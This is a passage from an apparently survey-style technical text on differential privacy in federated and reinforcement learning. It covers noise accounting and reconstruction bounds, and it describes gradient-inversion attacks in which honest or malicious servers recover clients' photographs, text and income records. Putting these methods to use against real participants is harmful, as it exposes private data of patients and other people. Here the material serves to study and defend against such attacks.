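Suppose a step picks two photographs with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4), and $C = 1$. The first gradient has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). With $\sigma = 1$, the noise might be (−0.7, 1.2), which is longer than the sum and changes it to (0.2, 1.6). With 600 photographs, the sum can be hundreds of times longer while the noise stays the same size, so large batches lose less accuracy.

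Clipping limits how much one photograph can change the sum, so that the noise can be made large enough to hide that change. Clipping alone gives no protection, because at a neuron that reads the raw input it shrinks the weight gradient and the bias gradient by the same factor, and dividing the first by the second still returns the input. Noise makes the result of that division wrong. In the earlier example, if the client adds noise of 0.9, −0.6 and 1.1 to the two weight gradients and the bias gradient, the division gives (1.25, −1.67) instead of the true input, (0.3, 0.8).

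Sampling strengthens the guarantee because the adversary doesn't know whether a given photograph was used in a step. It doesn't strengthen the guarantee against anyone who can see the selection, such as a server that chooses which phones take part in each round.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Training takes thousands of steps, and each gives the adversary another noisy look at the same data. The simplest way to account for this is to add the budgets, so that ten steps at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cost $\varepsilon = 1$. That overstates the loss, because the noise helps the adversary in some steps and misleads it in others. The *moments accountant* of Abadi and colleagues tracks how the loss varies and not only its upper limit. It shows that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps $T$:

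$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q \sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

Taking four times as many steps therefore doubles the budget. In their worked example, each step samples 1% of the data, $\sigma$ is 4, $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$ and training lasts 10,000 steps. The moments accountant gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, while the best earlier general theorem gives 9.34. The noise is the same in both cases, so the proven cap on the odds falls from a factor of about 11,000 to 3.5 only because the proof is better. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists later accountants, including some based on Rényi and Gaussian versions of DP.

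A privacy budget may be computed for a slightly different algorithm from the one that ran. Abadi and colleagues point out that their analysis assumes each step picks examples independently, whereas real training usually shuffles the examples and cuts them into batches for efficiency.

### Later processing cannot undo the guarantee

An attacker who receives a noisy gradient may try to remove the noise, for instance with a generative model trained on images of hospital corridors. The guarantee holds against any such attempt. If the attacker's program turns noisy gradients into pictures, then for any set of pictures, it produces one from that set exactly when the noisy gradient lies in a corresponding set of gradients. The definition limits how much one photograph can change the probability that the noisy gradient lies in that set, so the same limit applies to the probability of producing one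 of those pictures.

The guarantee covers anything later done with the noisy values, including averaging them with a neighbour's, training on them, or querying the finished model for years. It does not cover further use of the raw data. If a robot reports the same private number every day with fresh noise, a recipient can average the reports to estimate the number more accurately, so the privacy accounting must include every report.

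### Who adds the noise

Noise can be *local* (each participant adds enough to protect its own message), *central* (a trusted server adds it once, to the sum) or *distributed* (each participant adds a little under secure aggregation). The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) calls the central version the curator model.

When clients add independent noise, the variances add. If hiding one client's contribution takes noise with standard deviation $s$ and each of 1,000 clients adds that much, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about $32s$. Under distributed noise, each client adds only about $0.03s$, so the noise in the sum comes to $s$.

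| Noise | Who sees exact messages | Adversaries it limits | Noise in a sum over 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Only the sender | The server and everyone who reads later results | $32s$ |
| Central | The server | Fellow participants and users of the model | $s$ |
| Distributed | Only the sender, as long as secure aggregation holds | The server and everyone who reads later results | $s$ |

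Distributed noise relies on every assumption of the cryptography, since a single message with noise of $0.03s$ is almost unprotected if the server can read it. It also relies on clients to add their share of the noise and keep it secret. If two of three hospitals tell the server what noise they added, the server can subtract it, leaving only the third hospital's noise, with a standard deviation of $0.58s$.

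### A private bit and a hundred neighbours

Cooperating agents that send each other messages usually have no trusted curator, so Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, argue that each agent must add noise locally. They illustrate the drawback with a game called binary sums, in which each agent holds a private bit, 0 or 1, and has to estimate the sum of all the bits. For example, the agents could represent 101 hospitals, with each bit recording whether a hospital has an outbreak.

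Each agent uses *randomised response*. With probability

$$p = \frac{2}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

it replaces its bit with a fair coin flip, and otherwise it reports the truth. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is about 0.54. The coin happens to land on the true bit half the time, so the report is correct with probability 0.73 and wrong with probability 0.27. The ratio of the two is 2.7, or $e^{1}$, which is exactly what the definition allows.

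If 30 of the other 100 hospitals have an outbreak, a recipient will see about 41 reports of one, because coin flips pull every total towards 50. An agent that takes the reports at face value therefore overestimates by about 11. But if $p$ is common knowledge, the recipient can correct for this. It subtracts the 26.9 ones that the coin flips produce on average and divides by the share of reports that are not coin flips:

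$$\frac{40.8 - 26.9}{0.46} \approx 30$$

The correction uses only the noisy reports, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. It removes the bias but not the randomness. The standard error is about 9.6, so when the estimate is 30, the true number could easily be 20 or 40. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p$ is about 0.95 and the standard error is about 100. Since the true number is between 0 and 100, always guessing 50 would be more accurate.

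A trusted server that added noise once, to the sum, could achieve standard errors of about 1.4 and 14 at these two budgets. This advantage shrinks as the group gets smaller. With only two other agents, local reports at $\varepsilon = 1$ also have an error of about 1.4, but the true sum can then only be 0, 1 or 2. Neither method is very informative in a group that small, because hiding one member's value hides a large part of the sum.

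The other difficulty is repetition, because agents send messages at every step. If a hospital reports the same bit nine times, each time with fresh coin flips at $\varepsilon = 1$, a majority vote recovers the bit about 93% of the time. DPMAC samples which transitions feed into a message, adds Gaussian noise to the message and trains the senders with that noise.

### What counts as one unit

The definition compares datasets that differ in one unit, so its guarantee applies to that unit. In the experiments of Abadi and colleagues, the unit was one labelled image. With $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records together. A patient whom the robots photographed twenty times, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per photograph, therefore has a weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$. To protect the patient, the hospital would have to treat all twenty photographs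 as one unit and clip their joint contribution.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the compared datasets to differ in all the data that carry one unit's information. Swanberg and colleagues add that the standard guarantee fails when records are correlated, as successive frames from a robot's camera are.

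A record-level guarantee also does little against property inference, such as learning that half the people in a hospital's photographs wear protective gowns. That fact depends on many photographs, so noise that hides any single one doesn't hide it. Participant-level DP does address this, because the hospital clips its whole update and the noise is large enough to hide the difference between that update and any other. With 1,000 phones the average can still be useful, but with three hospitals the same noise has to hide a third of everything the model could learn in a round.

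In reinforcement learning, the protected unit can be a transition, a whole trajectory or a reward function. Privacy budgets add up over the transitions in a trajectory, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per transition weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$ for a trajectory of 100 steps.

### Why a budget that reveals membership can still block reconstruction

A small privacy budget $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) retrained the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and got 62% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$, 89% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 94% without noise. A hospital might accept that outsiders can tell whether it used a photograph, as long as they can't recreate it. It would then need to know whether $\varepsilon = 10$ is enough to prevent that.

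Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, answer it for a very strong opponent, who knows the training algorithm, the finished model and every record except one. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the best guess made without looking at the model comes within a chosen distance of the missing record. If training satisfies DP with $\delta = 0$, no attack can come that close with a probability above

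$$\kappa \, e^{\varepsilon}$$

Membership inference starts from two possibilities, so the chance of a blind guess being right, $\kappa$, is one half, and even a moderate $\varepsilon$ makes the bound meaningless. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car whose number plate has four unknown digits, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000 tries. At $\varepsilon = 4$ the bound multiplies that chance by 55, so the adversary succeeds at most 0.55% of the time. At the same $\varepsilon$, a membership attack can be right 98% of the time, because it starts from even odds. The odds of guessing the plate would have to grow about 10,000-fold just to become even.

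Balle and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes harder as records gain dimensions, and photographs have thousands. If the adversary knows only a limit on a record's size, the chance of a close reconstruction shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if $\varepsilon$ also rises, provided it rises more slowly. Conversely, they prove that a computation must satisfy DP if it resists exact reconstruction well enough for every possible pair of candidates, so membership inference is reconstruction with only two candidates.

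These limits all depend on how little the adversary already knows, and in reinforcement learning the adversary may know a lot. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the rule of Swanberg and colleagues gives an adversary who considers the robot's 15,000 possible transitions in the earlier example equally likely at most a 0.36% chance of naming the right one. An adversary who knows where the robot was a step earlier has only 15 candidates, and the limit rises to 80%. Swanberg and colleagues also cover attacks on many people at once. If a blind guess about each of 1,000 patients is right 1% of the time, the adversary expects 10 successes without the model and at most about 27 with it at $\varepsilon = 1$.

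### The same budget can carry different risks

The bound $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ is crude for DP-SGD because it uses only the final privacy budget, not the training steps that led to it. Hayes and colleagues derived a bound directly from the distribution of the noisy gradients. Their adversary sees every noisy gradient, knows all training records but one, and has ten candidates for the missing record. The attack subtracts the gradients of the known records, compares what is left with each candidate's gradient, and picks the best match. On CIFAR-10 its success rate came very close to the bound, so there is little room to improve either the attack or the proof.

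One comparison fixed the privacy budget at $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ over 100 steps of training on handwritten digits. When each step sampled 1% of the data, no attack could pick the right candidate more than about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing. When each step used 99% of the data, with more noise to compensate, the limit was about 35%. Two systems with the same privacy budget can therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist reconstruction.

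Kulynych and colleagues replace the two numbers with a curve that gives, for every false-alarm rate, the largest share of members that any membership attack can find. They prove that the chance of re-identifying someone, guessing an attribute or reconstructing a record is at most the curve's value at a false-alarm rate equal to the blind-guess probability. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, released at $\varepsilon = 10.6$, the upper bound on an attacker's advantage over blind guessing is more than 99 percentage points with a standard conversion, 73 with an analysis based on Rényi DP and 52 with the curve. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) sets the noise directly from a tolerated attack risk, which requires less noise. It also warns that noise chosen to limit an attacker's average advantage can allow more successful attacks at very low false-alarm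 rates, where a few people are exposed with near certainty.

The most recent bound concerns partial reconstruction. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) compares the number of bits that DP-SGD can reveal about a record with the uncertainty in the data, and derives a minimum average error for any attack. This minimum is given as a share of the error from guessing the average image, which is the best blind guess. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the minimum pixel error is 68% to 75% of that baseline across the paper's four image datasets. On photographs of faces it is still 51% at $\varepsilon = 16$, where the classifier's accuracy was one percentage point below that of a model without noise. But the bound is an average over the population, so an unusual face may be easier to recover. It also assumes that records are independent.

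### Protecting whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning the output includes actions, and a person's own actions must depend on that person's state. A robot couldn't navigate if its route had to be almost equally likely wherever it was standing. Theorists therefore use *joint differential privacy*, which requires that everything the other users see be almost as likely if one user's data were different, but exempts that user's own actions. The central learner still sees the real trajectories. Under *local* DP, users add noise to their trajectories before the learner sees them.

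Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, prove the first guarantees of this kind for several learners. They consider two players with opposite goals and protect the whole trajectory of a pair of users. Their algorithm counts how often each pair of actions in each state led to each next state, adds noise to the counts, and plans from the noisy counts, so the planning is mere processing of protected numbers. They measure its cost by *regret*, the reward lost during learning compared with optimal play. With $S$ states, $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, $H$ steps per run and $T$ steps in total, the regret is at most of the order

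$$\sqrt{H^2 S A B T} + \frac{H^3 S^2 A B}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{(joint)}, \qquad \sqrt{H^2 S A B T} + \frac{S^2 A B \sqrt{H^5 T}}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{(local)}$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the price of learning without any privacy. Under joint DP the extra term hardly grows with $T$, so in the long run privacy costs almost nothing. The long run can be very long, however. With 100 states, three actions each, ten steps per run and $\varepsilon = 1$, and leaving out the constants and logarithms, the extra term outweighs the first until about 90 billion steps. Under local DP the extra term grows as fast as the first and stays larger by a factor of nearly 100,000. These are worst-case bounds, and a real system may do much better, but they don't promise that it will.

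The theorem covers opponents but not teammates. Results for single learners apply to a team whose trainer sees the full state and chooses everyone's actions, because such a team is mathematically a single learner with one combined action. They don't apply to robots that each see only their own corridor. For single learners, *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (Rio, Barlier and Colin, 2025) applies the clipping and noise of DP-SGD to policy gradients and guarantees privacy for whole trajectories. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) found fundamental gaps in recent claims of improved regret, so some earlier theory should be read with caution. *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (2026) instead adds noise to the sequence of states as it unfolds, and leaves sequences that include actions to future work.

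### Protecting the reward function

*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yi He, 2026) protects each user's trajectory and reward function together as one record under joint DP. The learner reuses old trajectories every time it re-evaluates its policy, and each reuse weakens the privacy guarantee, so the algorithm updates the policy only once per batch of runs. Over $K$ runs the regret grows like $K^{3/4}$, as it does for the corresponding method without noise, and privacy adds terms that grow like $K^{5/8}$ and $K^{1/2}$. The theorem covers a single learner that sees each user's full reward function after every run, so it protects users from each other but not from the learner.

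*Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) studies teams whose behaviour anyone can watch, like delivery robots in a corridor. An observer could infer from the robots' routes what each hospital values. To protect those values, the method adds Gaussian noise to the table of rewards before computing a policy. The policy and routes are then produced without using the original rewards again, so watching the robots reveals no more than the noisy table would.

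Benvenuti and colleagues found that the policy performs better when each agent adds noise to its own table than when someone adds it to the joint table, which averages the agents' rewards, although central noise usually works better. With three robots and three actions each, one entry in north's table affects nine entries in the joint table, one for each combination of the other robots' actions. Each of the nine changes by a third as much, so the total change has the same Euclidean length as the change to north's table. The joint table therefore needs noise as large as a single robot's table does, whereas averaging three separately noised tables reduces the noise by a factor of 1.7. In simulations at $\varepsilon = 1.3$, privacy reduced the total reward by as little as 5% on average.

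The guarantee applies to a change in one entry of the table. If a hospital's preference for blood samples over linen affects 100 entries, hiding that preference as well as a change in one entry takes ten times as much noise.

Noise in the table would also weaken the attack on networked critics, in which a neighbour recovers a robot's reward of 2.5 with one subtraction and one division. The neighbour would recover the noisy reward instead, as long as the robot draws the noise once and trains on that noisy value at every visit. If the robot drew fresh noise each time, the neighbour could average the rewards from 100 visits and cut the noise by a factor of ten.

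## Attack experiments on image, text and tabular models

In laboratory tests, attackers have recovered exact photographs, sentences and income records from the gradients of supervised models. Their success depends mainly on the type of network, the batch size and whether the server may change the model it sends out.

### From facts about the data to the data itself

In 2019, Luca Melis and colleagues showed that a participant in joint training can learn about the others' data from the model's updates. Their attacker could tell whether someone had trained on a particular record and when a certain person first appeared in the photographs used to train a gender classifier.

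In the same year, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* by Zhu and colleagues recovered the training data itself rather than facts about it. The attack worked on small batches and simple networks. Geiping and colleagues extended gradient matching to deeper networks in 2020, but large batches remained hard. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran earlier attacks on a small convolutional network with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 photographs. The method of Geiping and colleagues reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels, so a typical pixel was off by more than a quarter of the brightness range. FedLeak, a 2025 attack, reached 21 decibels, an error of about 9% of that range. With batches of 256 photographs, neither produced a recognisable picture.

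Bouros and Liavas found the same decline in a trained network of three fully connected layers. They slowed it by keeping the search close to the small subspace that must contain the batch. They measured the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to score how different two pictures are, with 0 for identical pictures. At a batch size of 64, the method of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.48 and the best subspace attack scored 0.21. At 256, the scores were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.58.

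The subspace attack worked better when the attacker overestimated the batch size. An attacker searching for 16 pictures may find one twice and miss another. Searching for 32 instead improved one variant's score from 0.16 to 0.03. That score counts only the best 16 results, so it applies only if the attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones.

In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on images similar to the victim's to clean up the noisy output of existing attacks. This raised perceptual similarity to the originals by up to 46%. However, the cleaned pictures are weaker evidence of what the gradient leaked than they appear to be, because convincing details may come from the diffusion model's training images.

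### Why isolation alone runs out

Exact recovery avoids this doubt. The simplest version needs a neuron in a fully connected first layer that *isolates* a photograph, meaning that it is the only photograph in the batch that activates the neuron. The neuron's gradient ratio then equals that photograph.

Geometry limits how many records neurons can isolate. A neuron with ReLU activation splits the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and responds only to inputs on one side. Suppose a batch holds five patient records with two measurements each and, when plotted, four lie at the corners of a square and one at its centre. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other records, but a line with the centre on its active side always has at least one corner there too, so no neuron can isolate the central record.

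Francesco Diana and colleagues proved the general rule in 2025. Isolation can recover no more records than the batch's *convex hull* has corners, where the hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. If records with $F$ measurements are spread evenly through a ball, the number of corners in a batch of $B$ records grows in proportion to

$$B^{(F-1)/(F+1)}$$

With two measurements, the number of corners grows as the cube root of $B$, so a batch eight times as large has only twice as many. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the exponent is 0.9993 and nearly every photograph would be a corner. The bound therefore matters most for tables with few columns.

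Another obstacle with photographs is that few neurons respond to just one of them. If every neuron had a 50% chance of responding to each photograph, the chance that exactly one of 100 photographs activates a given neuron would be about $10^{-28}$. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi explain that some neurons in a network with random weights still isolate a photograph because their weights oppose the average picture, so only unusual pictures activate them. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues had exploited such rare activations with a malicious server that sets the weights so that neurons seldom respond. With 1,000 neurons, they recovered about half of a batch of 100.

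SPEAR, which Dimitar Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2024, works without isolated records. The weight gradient of a layer is the product of two tables, one holding the photographs and the other holding each photograph's effect on each neuron. Many pairs of tables have the same product, so SPEAR searches for the pair whose table of effects has many exact zeros. The correct pair has these zeros because a photograph has no effect on a neuron it leaves inactive. SPEAR recovers ImageNet batches of up to about 25. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, its successor SPEAR++ recovers batches of about 65 with 1,000 neurons and fails at 150. *No More Guessing* reports batches of up to 200 for this line of work, and the difference probably comes from wider layers. Both attacks need a batch smaller than the number of values in a record, which excludes many tabular datasets.

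### Peeling a batch record by record

The cascading attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, published in September 2026, gets past the convex-hull bound by subtracting each recovered record's contribution from the gradient and searching the remainder. In the example with five patients, the attacker first recovers the four corner records. Once the attacker subtracts their contributions, only the central record remains, and any neuron it activates isolates it.

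The attacker in the main experiment only observes. The client computes one FedSGD gradient on a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons in a fully connected first layer, and the attacker recovers the following share of the batch:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
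| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST handwritten characters | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's main figure of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other datasets. For batches of 256, the attack does not recover most of any batch. In one such batch, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 pictures, after which none of the remaining neurons isolated a picture.

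The attack exposes unusual pictures first because they activate neurons that rarely respond. In the experiments, these pictures were often dark. In a hospital's data, the equivalent would be the patients who differ most from the rest, who may also be easiest to identify.

Several conditions limit how far these results apply to a working system. The abstract describes an "honestly trained network", but the passive experiments used random starting weights, so they apply to the first round of training. The network had only two layers, and the computations used 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 32-bit or shorter formats common in training. The attack also depends on exact subtraction, since an error in one recovered record corrupts every later step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi ran no tests with noise or other defences, and left training with several local steps and networks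 with convolutional first layers to future work.

A malicious server can make the cascade last longer by adjusting the biases in the first layer. The idea comes from error-correcting codes that rebuild a message from scrambled pieces. The biases should make a few neurons respond to one record, many to two or three, and some to many more, so that each subtraction leaves another neuron with a single record. When the server tuned the biases on a batch of similar data, it recovered batches of 512 motion-sensor records in full, although isolation does worst on this kind of data. Without similar data, it still recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs.

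### Photographs behind convolutional layers

Most image classifiers don't start with a fully connected layer, so earlier malicious attacks often inserted one in front of the network, which a client could notice. Gong and colleagues changed only the weights and biases.

In this attack, the server gives all neurons in an existing fully connected layer the same weights but different biases. Every neuron then computes the same score for a photograph, and its bias sets how high that score must be for it to respond. If one neuron responds to photograph A and the next to both A and B, subtracting A's contribution leaves only B's. Division then gives the features of B that entered the layer, which the attacker has to turn back into a picture.

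The server fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the later layers to pass their input on almost unchanged, so the features are close to a simple scrambling of the picture. There are often fewer features than pixels, so many pictures could produce the same features. Because natural pictures consist mostly of a few strong frequency components, the attacker looks among these candidates for the one with the fewest components.

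On ImageNet, the copies had an average quality of 105 decibels for batches of 32, an error of about a thousandth of one per cent, and 42 decibels for batches of 256. An older active attack that also isolates photographs, adapted to the same network, scored between 15 and 17 decibels. On photographs of skin lesions, the newer attack reached 121 decibels for batches of 32 and 38 for batches of 256. Averages in decibels can hide failures, because a few near-perfect copies raise the average more than several bad ones lower it. For a batch of 384, Gong and colleagues expect two layers of 1,024 neurons each to separate just over 80% of the photographs.

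They also give a bound on the reconstruction error, but it is much looser than their experimental results. They put the bound at a mean squared error of about 0.25 and equate this with 54 decibels, which is right only if brightness runs from 0 to 255. Their inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so the bound allows a typical error of half a standard deviation.

The attack still worked on the total change after several local steps, although with batches of only eight. It also worked when ten clients used secure aggregation, but in that test the server sent each client a different model. Clients can prevent this by tying their masks to the model they received. Gong and colleagues assume that clients reject a changed architecture but trust the weights. A client that inspected the weights would find a layer of identical neurons and several layers that do nothing.

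### Proving that a record is real

An attacker can see when a photograph is badly reconstructed, but may not notice that a reconstructed record mixes two people's incomes and ages, because the mixture can look like a real record. *No More Guessing* gives a malicious server a way to check whether a reconstructed record is correct.

The server again gives many neurons the same weights and different biases, so that their parallel boundaries cut the data into slices. It sets the later layers so that subtracting the rescaled gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the records in the slice between their boundaries. CTP, an earlier attack by the same group, kept halving every occupied slice until it was narrower than a preset width, then treated each one as holding a single record. If two records were closer than that width, it returned a mixture of them.

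The new attack relies on a single record's result always pointing in the same direction. Between rounds, the server changes the weights of the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes. If a slice holds only the record (1, 2), its result might be (0.2, 0.4) in one round and (0.5, 1.0) in the next, and both are multiples of (1, 2). If the slice also holds (3, 1), the two records might be multiplied by 0.2 and 0.1 in one round and by 0.1 and 0.3 in the next. The results are then (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.5), which point in different directions, so the server cuts the slice again.

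In a test on 2,048 income records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, without producing any false ones, and certified them in the twelfth. It also recovered the income that the model was learning to predict. CTP needed 20 rounds, even with the ideal width, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, CTP had found nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. When the width was too large, about 8% of its records stayed false however long it ran.

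*No More Guessing* tests its attack on a client that computes its gradient on the same 2,048 records in every round. Hospitals that train together for months might reuse records this way, but a phone that joins once would not. The attack also requires a fully connected first layer and an attacker who knows the limits on the values in each column. The paper leaves tests of defences to future work.

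### Recovering text exactly

Attacks on text can exploit the language model's fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who knows the model can test every token in the vocabulary against the gradient.

DAGER, a 2024 attack, recovers text from the gradient of a transformer's attention layers. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs to the layer. Suppose a text has two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every weighted sum of these has a third number equal to the sum of the first two. A candidate token with embedding (1, 0, 1) fits this rule, but one with (1, 1, 0) doesn't, so it can't have been in the text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a wrong token rarely passes. The attacker then builds sentences from the remaining tokens and tests them against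 the next layer, where each token's input also depends on the tokens around it.

The test fails when the batch has as many different inputs as an embedding has numbers, because the mixtures can then point in any direction and every token passes. TIGER, a successor from 2026, combines evidence from several layers. Bouros and Liavas report that this improves the recovered text and robustness to noise.

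### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Many organisations now start from a large pretrained model and adjust only a small part of it. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose *rank* sets how many independent directions each adjustment can have. Clients send gradients only for the added matrices, which reduces communication and gives an attacker less information. DAGER can then handle no more tokens than the rank, so at rank 16 it fails on a 20-token text.

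Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, tested whether LoRA also protects images. They attacked vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use *positional embeddings* to record where each patch belongs. These embeddings are frozen in LoRA training and produce no gradient, so reconstructions often contained the right patches in the wrong places.

The server tells clients to use a model with trainable positional embeddings in every layer, because the gradients of these embeddings show where the image patches go. For single CIFAR-10 images, this raised the reconstruction quality of GIAS, an attack that searches with a pretrained image generator, from 16 to 26 decibels. The typical pixel error fell from 16% to 5%. Quality rose from 12 to 20 decibels on photographs of faces and from 9 to 21 on photographs of cars. At a lower rank of 16, the improvement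 was still more than 10 decibels.

Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it discloses the architecture and the extra embeddings improve the model. But the server also chooses the architecture to make the attack easier, so the clients' only protection is understanding what the design reveals.

The attack's advantage shrinks as updates mix more data. With batches of four pictures it still reached 21 decibels, but with batches of 16 and 32 its advantage was small. After two to eight local steps on 16 pictures, it reached 13 to 14 decibels, a typical error of more than 20%.

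### Pruning, rounding and other defences without a proof

Many proposed defences alter the gradient in ways that are meant to make it harder to invert, but there is no proven limit on what an attacker can still learn. *Pruning* sends only the largest entries, and *quantisation* rounds entries to fewer digits. Both also reduce the amount of data sent, so a system may already use them.

Neither pruning nor rounding necessarily prevents the exact calculation. In the earlier one-neuron example, the weight gradients are −0.15 and −0.40, the bias gradient is −0.5 and the input is (0.3, 0.8). Pruning the smallest number hides the first input value, but the attacker can still divide −0.40 by −0.5 to get the second, 0.8, exactly. Rounding to one decimal place turns −0.15 into −0.2, so the attacker gets (0.4, 0.8), which is wrong but close. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the attacker's pictures became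 worse as clients sent fewer bits or fewer entries, but they were always better than those of the older active attack.

Clients can also distort their pictures before training, for example by rotating them or shifting the colours. Gong and colleagues tested a version of this defence that searches for the distortions that best confuse an attacker. Their attack recovered the distorted pictures at 87 decibels. It does not undo the distortion, but a patient can still be seen in a rotated photograph.

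*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compared several defences against five attacks using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The networks used sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. The table shows the results for the method of Geiping and colleagues and for CI-Net, a newer attack that uses a generative network. Of the defences, Soteria masks part of the last layer's gradient, and *gradient dropout* removes gradient entries at random.

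| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | CI-Net, CIFAR-10 | CI-Net, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Noise, scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Noise, scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
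| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Pruning worked against the 2020 attack, but CI-Net recovered pictures with a similarity of 0.85 from pruned gradients. The results also depend on the data. Soteria weakened CI-Net on CIFAR-10 but not on chest X-rays.

Ren and Zhang's own method, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient and scales it to keep the angle between the true and noisy gradients constant. Training therefore keeps moving in a useful direction, which explains the small loss of accuracy. They also state a theorem that NODE has the same differential-privacy budget as ordinary Gaussian noise.

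That theorem can't be right, because anyone who has the true gradient can recognise it in NODE's output. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) and NODE adds (−19.6, 14.7), which is perpendicular to it, so the client sends (−16.6, 18.7). The dot product of this output with (3, 4) is 25, the squared length of (3, 4), whatever perpendicular noise the client drew. The wrong candidate (4, 3) has the same length but gives −10.3. A server that knows all but one record in a batch can compute the gradient for each possible missing record and see which one passes this check. Differential privacy requires that the same output could plausibly have come from either record, and here it almost never could. None of the five attacks in the comparison uses this check, so NODE's low scores are evidence of protection only against those attacks, not against membership inference.

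### How much noise stops an attack

Ordinary noise degrades reconstructions, but preventing them can take a lot of it. Bouros and Liavas clipped the gradients and added Gaussian noise, using batches of 32. On their small network, the attacker could still recover recognisable versions of some pictures when the noise had as much total energy as the gradient. On VGG-16, a much larger network, the attacker could do so even when the noise had about 30 times the energy of the gradient.

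These were tiny amounts of noise by the standards of DP-SGD. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ was 0.0046 for the small network and 0.0026 for VGG-16, while the worked example by Abadi and colleagues uses 4, roughly 900 times the small network's value. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, so even a little noise in each adds up to more than the gradient itself. Noise far too weak for a useful privacy guarantee can therefore block the attacks available at the time, though a later attack may work on noisier gradients. Bouros and Liavas added the noise only when they collected the gradients, so their results don't show how much it would reduce accuracy.

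In Ren and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, noise at a scale of 0.004 reduced CI-Net's similarity score from 0.99 to 0.29 and accuracy from 91% to 85%. Noise at a quarter of that scale lowered accuracy by four points but barely affected CI-Net.

A server that manipulates the model can recover data despite more noise. Gong and colleagues added Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ to gradients from batches of 32 ImageNet images and still recovered pictures with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 decibels, a typical error of about 10% of the pixel range. Smaller privacy budgets, which require more noise, significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

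Badiya and colleagues tested the effects of clipping and noise separately in their attack on LoRA. Without a defence, the reconstructed pictures had a similarity of 0.79 to the originals. Clipping alone lowered this only to 0.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.03, leaving almost no resemblance.

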